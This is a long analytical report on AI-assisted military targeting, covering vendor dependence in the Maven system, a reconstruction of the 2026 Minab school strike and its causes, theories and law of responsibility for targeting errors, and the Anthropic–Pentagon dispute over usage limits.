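In 2022 the repair of Maven's detectors depended on companies responding when called. They did respond, but during a war that had their sympathy and their government's full attention. In other cases, Manson says, suppliers' algorithms for drones never arrived on time, and one obstacle was that some companies thought their own algorithms were good enough without Maven's. A supplier may also restrict how customers use its models, but upkeep can fail even when both sides agree on the permitted uses.

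A change of ownership can end a supplier's support for a military system. When Google left Maven after its employees protested, a small company, Xnor.ai, maintained Google's algorithms. Xnor.ai stopped working for Maven after Apple bought it.

The platform comes from Palantir. Bateman, a former Pentagon official, worries that a company so central to the military could raise its prices or stop innovating. One person told Manson that eventually "you've just got to pick a horse and ride it". That argument has some merit, because a single platform makes it easier to keep common names and formats. For cloud computing, however, the Pentagon signed up four companies.

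Depending on a vendor is less risky if the customer can take its work elsewhere. NGA says its imagery models can now run on other machine-learning platforms. The labelled images and test sets matter more than the models, because another company can use the images to train a replacement and the government can use the test sets to check it. In 2025 NGA also began training commercial models on its own reporting, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in 'Year of AI,' Whitworth Says* (2025). If the contracts let the companies keep the improved models, NGA will depend on those companies to maintain models trained on its analysts' work.

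## The Minab school strike: which human task failed?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southeastern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and US military records still listed it as part of that base.

The Pentagon has kept the findings of its inquiry secret. Investigators gave them to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, in April, according to Egypt Independent. In May, the command's head said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school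 strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military assessment put it at fault within two weeks, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us". Anyone can check the satellite images of the school, but nearly everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials.

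### From naval base to school

A fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images by The New York Times (2026). Watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. Workers painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and finds an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened.

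The school remained inside the same walled compound as the base, which belonged to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It was one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some pupils were children of officers who worked next door, and others came from local families. The experts the Post consulted said the school's location did not make it a legitimate target.

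### A note in the wrong tool

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported this, as cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official similarly told the AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the information didn't spread well enough between agencies.

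The two accounts agree on the date but may come from the same people. They differ on whether the note included the word "school" or only described new walls and entrances. The word "school" should have been enough to take the building off any target list, while a description of walls and entrances would have needed someone to follow it up.

Analysts reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database, according to The Decoder, which also reports that the imagery in use was seven years old. The age of the imagery does not fully explain the error, because an image from 2019 should have shown the school's entrances and play area, which had been there for at least two years. Analysts needed newer images to see the walls that separated a medical clinic from the rest of the compound in 2022, but not to see the school. Perhaps nobody looked at the old image again, or perhaps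 analysts expected a naval base and interpreted the image that way.

### From the record to the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, gave Central Command data with a code that marked the school building as military. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the strike coordinates. The New York Times reported both steps, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the DIA held newer information or how the old data had reached Central Command.

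Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The DIA had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, which may explain why an error about one naval building lasted so long.

The Maven Smart System included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, according to the Bloomberg investigation that EconoTimes summarises. Bloomberg's sources were people involved in the internal review. It is unclear whether Maven ranked the site before or after officers produced the coordinates, or how much its ranking affected their choice.

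Early speculation centred on Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but according to The New York Times, the model doesn't create targets directly but helps officers identify points of interest. Defense One also objected to accounts that credited Claude with the work of the whole Maven platform. None of these reports shows that Claude picked the school.

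### The review before the strike

Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the compound would have been a deliberate target from a list that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision to compare new images with old ones. The officials were describing common practice and didn't know whether anyone had requested such a comparison for Minab.

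American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's sources.

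O'Connor mentions press reports that the military ignored warnings, but doesn't identify who gave the warnings. If the reports refer to the 2019 note, "ignored" is probably too strong, because the people choosing targets apparently never saw it.

### The attack

Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached the school, teachers called parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

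The AP's analysis of satellite images found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, although the AP could not verify the number. A video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

The UN mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. This fits the preliminary American account, in which officers aimed at the building because their data listed it as military. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes in Iran, as Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, also reported. Anzalone writes that the United States "intentionally targeted"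 the school, but the official who spoke to the AP said the staff who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

### How many people died

Doctors at the local hospital counted at least 108 bodies by the end of the day and warned that the number was probably too low. Later counts vary because explosions had left many bodies unrecognisable and Iran restricted access to the city. In March, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (Türk, 2026) cited a reported 168 dead.

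| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars, from names it verified | 157, and possibly up to 168 | 123 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| Newsweek, November | 156 | 120 | O'Connor |
| US public radio, March | At least 165 | "Many" | WBHM |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | "Most" | The New York Times |
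| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Egypt Independent |

The most reliable minimum is 157, because Airwars identified each person. The dead included 26 members of the school's staff and five parents who each also lost at least one child. Türk's 168 included teachers and other staff, so the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, may mistakenly give a total as the number of children.

### Did people fail to update and check the record?

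Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists for missing changes in satellite images, and for either missing public information about the school or failing to enter it in the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, likewise argues that the main problem is a "deeply flawed decision-making process" for choosing targets, whether or not it includes AI.

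American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the air strike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

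A shortage of targeting staff may again have contributed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely fill targeting jobs in 2017. But he said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

One person could have kept the school from being targeted by correcting one entry at any point in the ten years before the war. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school comes off the list. The children would still have been in danger, because the military wanted to destroy buildings a short walk away. But the staff would then have had to estimate the harm to the school from those strikes, and could have attacked at night, when the classrooms were empty.

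Albergotti's further claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this error is less convincing, because it compares the actual staff with a hypothetical use of software. Software can compare images and search business listings, but apparently nobody had set up Maven, which was already in use, to do this for targets that were already on the list.

### Did officers trust Maven too much?

Bloomberg reported in September that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists old intelligence, old imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes that Pentagon investigators found. In March, however, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

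These accounts may describe different parts of the same failure. The wrong label existed before the Army first tried Maven in 2020, so Maven did not create it. Maven could still have made the label look more trustworthy, because an officer who sees a site on a ranked list may assume somebody has recently checked it.

If their screens showed the age of the imagery, officers had a reason to doubt the recommendation. No public account describes what they saw, so it is unclear whether automation bias affected their decision.

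An officer who doubted Maven and looked up the site in the official database would have found the same label, so distrust alone would not have saved the school. The officer would also have needed to look at a recent image or search the internet, and to have the authority to hold the target.

Speed probably affected the total number of mistakes more than it affected this one. The staff had years to find the error at Minab, and a few extra hours on 27 February would have helped only if somebody had spent them checking sources outside the database. But the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If one in every 1,000 entries were a civilian building labelled as military, those strikes would have hit about one such building on the first day and 13 within the month. A slower campaign would have hit fewer of them and left more time to correct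 the rest.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI merely copies existing military tasks, he said, "it can speed up that type of error".

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. If Maven displayed the label exactly as it appeared in the database, Palantir's statement is correct in a narrow sense, because the software worked as its builders intended. But Palantir later helped change Maven so that it would flag doubtful records, a useful check that the earlier version lacked. It is unclear who should have asked for that check. Lewis said that militaries rarely request features to prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them.

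### Would more civilian-harm staff have caught it?

Starting in 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Crootof. Congress also directed it to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. After Pete Hegseth became defense secretary, he cut that office sharply. Crootof writes that the Pentagon eliminated the posts and closed the institutions, but the AP and WBHM describe a much smaller office that still exists.

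The office's jobs included updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who joined the office in 2024, told the AP that the cuts stopped this work. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

The cuts are well documented, but their effect on Minab is not. Bryant also said that when he worked at the Pentagon, people there already knew the no-strike list was out of date. The office therefore had about two years to find the school before Hegseth arrived, but did not. Its staff had to cover the whole world, and nobody has reported that they were about to review Minab.

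The argument is stronger for the team at Central Command, which reportedly shrank from ten people to one shortly before the war. If comparing a recent image with public maps and listings took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 first-day targets would take 500 hours. Working 12 hours a day, ten people would finish in just over four days, while one person would need about six weeks. The full team could realistically have checked every target if it had received the list a week in advance, though this would have helped only if commanders acted on what it found. Bloomberg's sources said that decisions about the team's role, as well as the staff cuts, kept specialists from assessing the site, so restoring the posts might not have been enough.

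Of the three explanations, the failure to maintain the record has the best support. Several news organisations reported it independently, and public satellite images confirm that the record was wrong. This failure explains why the school was on the list, but not why it stayed there after the review. Excessive trust in Maven and the absence of specialists could both help explain that, and choosing between them would require the unpublished findings.

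### What the military changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag contradictory entries, and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has also added more open-source intelligence, such as public maps and business listings, and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

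Both the public listings and the image comparison could have exposed the error at Minab. Neither the military nor Palantir appears to have published how many wrong entries the new version finds, or how often it raises a false alarm.

An invented example shows why both numbers matter. A list of 1,000 targets contains 10 civilian buildings. Maven flags 8 of them, but also flags about 50 (5 percent) of the 990 real military sites. At half an hour each, analysts can check those 58 entries in 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But about six in seven flags will be false alarms, so analysts under pressure may start to dismiss the flags. The two unflagged civilian buildings could also become less likely to get a careful look than before, because they appear to have passed the software's check.

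Refreshing planned targets reduces that danger because the rule applies whether or not Maven has raised a flag. It would also have forced a review of Minab, although the reviewers would have had to examine new evidence rather than just redate the old entry.

### Why Maven cannot correct the database

Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself, and The Yeshiva World reports that Maven cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. Central Command uses Maven to read and combine records that other organisations maintain. The DIA oversees the main target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

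An analyst at Central Command who sees a flag can therefore ask for the target to be removed from the day's list, but MIDB will still list it as military until someone at the DIA changes the entry. Another headquarters could use the same entry a month later. The flag won't help them if nobody passes it on, just as the 2019 note didn't help the officers who planned the strike on Minab.

Letting Maven rewrite the database would create other risks. One wrong inference would reach every command that uses the record. Iran could also protect a real barracks by adding a fake school to an online map, which is a reason to have a person examine the evidence before changing an entry.

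It would be safer to send every flag to the DIA as a request for correction and block the target until a DIA analyst had answered it. The DIA would then need enough analysts to answer quickly, or commanders would soon ask to bypass the block.

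## How responsibility is divided between commanders, operators and builders

Calling the analysts, officers, software engineers and missile crews involved in the Minab school strike "responsible" for it could mean any of three things.

- *Causing a harm* means that it would not have happened without what the person did or failed to do.
- *Being to blame* for it means having acted wrongly without a good excuse.
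- *Having a duty to prevent it* means holding a job, before anything goes wrong, that includes stopping it.

A crew that fires at the coordinates it receives causes any resulting deaths, but it isn't to blame for them if it had no way to check the coordinates. An officer who approves a target without looking at it is to blame even if the target turns out to be a real launcher. A database manager may have a duty to keep records current but deserve no blame for one wrong entry if they did the job as well as the budget allowed.

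### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can fairly answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to change that.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. If the operator follows the manual and the machine still fails, the manufacturer answers for it. If the operator ignores the manual, the operator does.
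3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a new case.
4. In such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a force may kill in war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned of the weapon's limits and cannot foresee its choices, or the commander, who sent the weapon out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Since he found nobody who could justly be held responsible, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

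Matthias's first step seems too strict. A builder who has measured a 5 percent error rate knows that about 50 of the next 1,000 labels will be wrong, but not which ones. People are commonly held responsible for such risks. For example, a commander who orders fire from an inaccurate gun is responsible for the shells that miss their target. Sparrow responded to the comparison with artillery by arguing that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices.

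His reply doesn't carry over to decision support, where a person chooses the target. This illustrates Wood and colleagues' warning that a critique of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. An officer who can press "Reject" can prevent the attack but may still lack relevant knowledge, like the officer in the farmyard example who could not open the image. But whoever put that image on another network and whoever set the pace of one request every 40 seconds could both have foreseen the result.

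Responsibility is harder to assign for errors that nobody looked for. Suppose a detector labels a tractor as a tank in snow, and nobody had tested it in snow. Whether anyone is to blame depends on whether that testing was anyone's job. If it wasn't, there is a gap in responsibility, but unlike the gap Matthias described, a ministry can close this one by giving somebody the job.

### The moral crumple zone

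The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the people who designed it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed when it was actually stuck open.

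Matthias and Sparrow expect that nobody will be answerable, while Elish expects the wrong person to be blamed. Elish's worry is more realistic for decision support, because a person approves the strike. The Pentagon's position is that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, which makes that person easy to identify.

The 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, fits her account fairly well. The Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The ship's commander and a chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018, but a court-martial could not have tried the engineers who designed the controls.

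The USS Vincennes disaster fits less well. Although the inquiry mostly faulted the crew, the Navy punished nobody aboard and later gave the captain a medal for his time in command. Operators can be blamed for an accident without being punished, and then neither they nor the designers have much reason to change.

The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse too much. An operator who approved an obviously wrong target can fairly be blamed if they had time, independent information, the necessary skill and the authority to refuse. Blaming the operator is unfair to the extent that somebody else withheld any of these.

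### The duty to check a target

The main legal duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, given the information, equipment and time available.

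In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), doctoral researcher Natali Gbele explains that a commander may rely on intelligence from others but has to consider how reliable it is. She argues that this duty now extends to the software that filters the intelligence. A commander in the field cannot test a model, so in practice this would mean asking for the model's measured error rate in present conditions and relying on it less if nobody can supply one. She also cites the point that journalists identified the Minab school from public sources, which suggests that the military could feasibly have done so too.

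Even without AI, when two agencies contribute to a mistake, neither may be held responsible. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 air campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought the aircrew who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. Lawyers for the officers at Central Command could make the same argument about information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

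Officers' responsibility depends partly on what they knew or should have known. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes a former DIA target analyst's account in a Sky documentary. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst said that many records went years without review, that analysts routinely warned senior personnel, and that the leadership considered this level of upkeep acceptable.

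Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that commanders should have known of the risk, and that relying on records known to be out of date is arguably reckless rather than a genuine accident. According to one former employee, the DIA's leaders received warnings. If that is accurate, the conclusion is stronger for them than for officers in another organisation, who might have known that the records were generally old without knowing anything about the school. Even that general knowledge would have been a reason to check recent images.

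The two lawyers also worry that fast operations will lower the legal standard, which is what a reasonable commander would have done. If every headquarters approves hundreds of targets a day, a quick look may come to seem reasonable because everyone does it. They say AI makes responsibility harder to attribute but doesn't remove it.

### When commanders answer for others

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, which software cannot do. If the staff honestly mistook a school for a barracks, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, even if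 the commander ran the headquarters badly.

Crootof accepts that criminal punishment for wartime acts should require wilful wrongdoing, but says this leaves a loophole for accidents. International courts have differed over whether recklessness can count as wilful, so the loophole's size is uncertain. A military can discipline its members for negligence, as the US Navy did after the McCain collision, without accusing them of a war crime.

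A state can be responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even where no individual is guilty, if that conduct breaks an international obligation, including the duty to take precautions. A state can also compensate victims without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655. That settlement took almost eight years and a case at the International Court of Justice. Civilians currently have no right to a remedy for accidental harm, and Crootof proposes permanent arrangements for compensating them. Payment would not depend on proving who in a long chain of people was at fault, which is an advantage where software has made the chain harder to trace.

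### Does decision-support software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only proposes targets.

Those who would exclude decision-support software from legal reviews of means of warfare compare it to binoculars or a map. They argue that if everything that influences an attack were a means of warfare, states would have to review weather forecasts and spreadsheets. Those who would include it answer that a target-ranking system can change whom a force attacks, while binoculars can do so only when someone is already looking through them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, share Rosen and Anderson-Samways's concern that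 debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, with comparatively little attention to decision support.

States could avoid the absurd results with a functional test, reviewing software that nominates, ranks or classifies targets but not software that only displays or transmits data. A review at the time of purchase would catch only some problems. A lawyer could find that a class such as "power targets" includes civilian buildings, but would have no reason to reject a truck detector that worked in the desert but would later fail in snow. Reviewers would need to set conditions for use and repeat the review after major changes.

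### Why builders rarely pay

The duty in Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, and an engineer who chose a default threshold two years earlier usually did neither. An engineer could be liable as an accomplice for knowingly helping to commit a war crime, but not for carelessness alone.

American civil law also protects builders. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who survived a crash into the sea and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

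1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Crootof writes that contractors "are indemnified from product liability", but this overstates the protection, since a supplier that fails to meet any one of the conditions loses this defence. Machine learning could make the first two conditions harder to meet. A specification for a hatch says which way it opens, but one for a detector may say that it should find 80 percent of trucks without saying which trucks or in what weather. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to report known faults but less reason to look for others, because it covers only dangers they know about.

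US case law also makes it harder for civilians harmed in combat to sue the government or its weapons makers. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It reasoned that in combat neither the government nor its weapons makers owe a duty of reasonable care to people the military attacks, even by mistake. Under that reasoning, regardless of what Maven displayed, the families in Minab would have little prospect of suing Palantir in the United States.

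One argument for protecting military suppliers from lawsuits is that a company that had to insure against every death in a war might refuse to supply the military or charge far more. Another is that judges are badly placed to second-guess design compromises between safety and combat performance. But the protection also means that lawsuits, which push makers of cars and medicines to find faults early, put little such pressure on military suppliers. Procurement officials have to apply that pressure through contracts and testing.

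### Accidents that begin in procurement

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that many accidents attributed to operators begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver, finishing each stage before starting the next. Operators get to comment near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

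He describes three ways this causes accidents. Designers produce confusing screens, fail to foresee how troops will use the system, and leave known faults in place because fixing them would cost too much.

In February 1991, a small timing error caused a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to fail to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored each tenth with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After about 100 hours of running, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong area.

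The designers of the Patriot missile system had not expected crews to run it for so long without restarting it. According to a 1992 investigation by the General Accounting Office, Israeli forces had reported the loss of accuracy two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran. The Army's Patriot office then warned users about "very long" running times but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Raytheon's engineers could fix the fault and the crew could have restarted the computer, but to do so in time, the crew needed someone to tell them how many hours it could safely run.

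Ding's account of the Vincennes disaster includes a design decision from the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, had served on ships with similar equipment in Vietnam. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. Without that indicator, the crew had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. Jaffe says the Navy reviewed the requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Ding counts more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the official report on the disaster and none to RCA.

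In training before the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, the Patriot missile system had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. A Defense Science Board task force said it was puzzled that nobody had made a robust fix.

Ding argues persuasively that designers contributed to these accidents. His cases are weaker evidence of how much the waterfall method raises the risk of an accident, because the contractors who built most other American military software also used it, and much of that software caused no disaster. He contrasts these accidents with Air Force planning software that was developed in short cycles with its users and helped during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, but one success is too little evidence to settle how much the method matters. He also acknowledges that several causes overlapped in each accident.

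Soldiers and engineers developed Maven together in short cycles, much as Ding recommends, yet it apparently had no adequate check for outdated records when the war with Iran began. Involving users gets rid of the faults that inconvenience them, but a wrong entry in the target database doesn't inconvenience anyone at headquarters, so someone else has to ask for that check.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

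The case for shared responsibility is that one person's blame does not reduce another's. If an analyst and a lawyer each skip a required check, both are fully to blame. Punishing only the analyst leaves the lawyer's habits unchanged. Investigators also find more fixable faults when they look at designers and procurement officials as well as operators.

One objection to sharing responsibility is that people who share a duty tend to leave it to each other. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used "the problem of many hands" to describe a related difficulty, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot identify who is responsible. Adding people can also make a check worse. In a hypothetical example, one careful reviewer catches 90 percent of wrong targets and misses 10 in 100. If five reviewers check the same list, but each relaxes because of the others and catches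 only 30 percent, about 17 in 100 (0.7⁵) get past all of them, assuming their errors are independent. If they all rely on the same database, they will tend to miss the same targets, and more will get through.

Several people can share the blame for one death, but each duty must be assigned to a particular person or post. For example, requiring a specific post to recheck every school within a kilometre of a planned strike is better than requiring everyone to ensure that the data is current, which gives nobody a definite task. Britain's JSP 936 goes some way towards assigning duties by calling for Responsible AI Senior Officers, as does Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to name an accountable person for each AI-assisted engagement.

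If the person named as responsible is a junior officer who cannot delay a strike, pay for new imagery or switch a model off, that officer can become another "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Anyone given a duty needs the authority and money to perform it. For most failures in targeting data, the responsible person should therefore be someone well senior to the analyst who clicks "Approve".

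### The Anthropic dispute

Builders can also try to limit how customers use their products. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as one over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for AI in war.

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited two uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They did not prohibit using Claude to help staff find targets that a person would then approve, so they would not have ruled out its use in Maven or in planning the Iran campaign.

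According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon had accepted the limits while it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

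In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as sabotage or spying. He also said he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

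The Pentagon used two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | No access to the model once the military has deployed it | Can change its behaviour in each new version |
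| Reason for the Pentagon's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower statute. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 act without meaning any harm, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

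The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The California court pointed out that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after calling it a danger, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

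### Should the government or the supplier set the limits?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If every supplier set its own rules for military use, officers planning an operation would have to consult several sets of terms, and a company could change its interpretation of those terms during a campaign. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, calls this "operational uncertainty". He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

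Officials said they had already had a warning when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The company has no switch that would let it turn off a deployed model, but the appeals court observed that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so the Pentagon still depends on the people who train new versions.

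Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding how AI models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. Crootof finds this credible because defence contractors usually have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a "lawful" standard would permit too much. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

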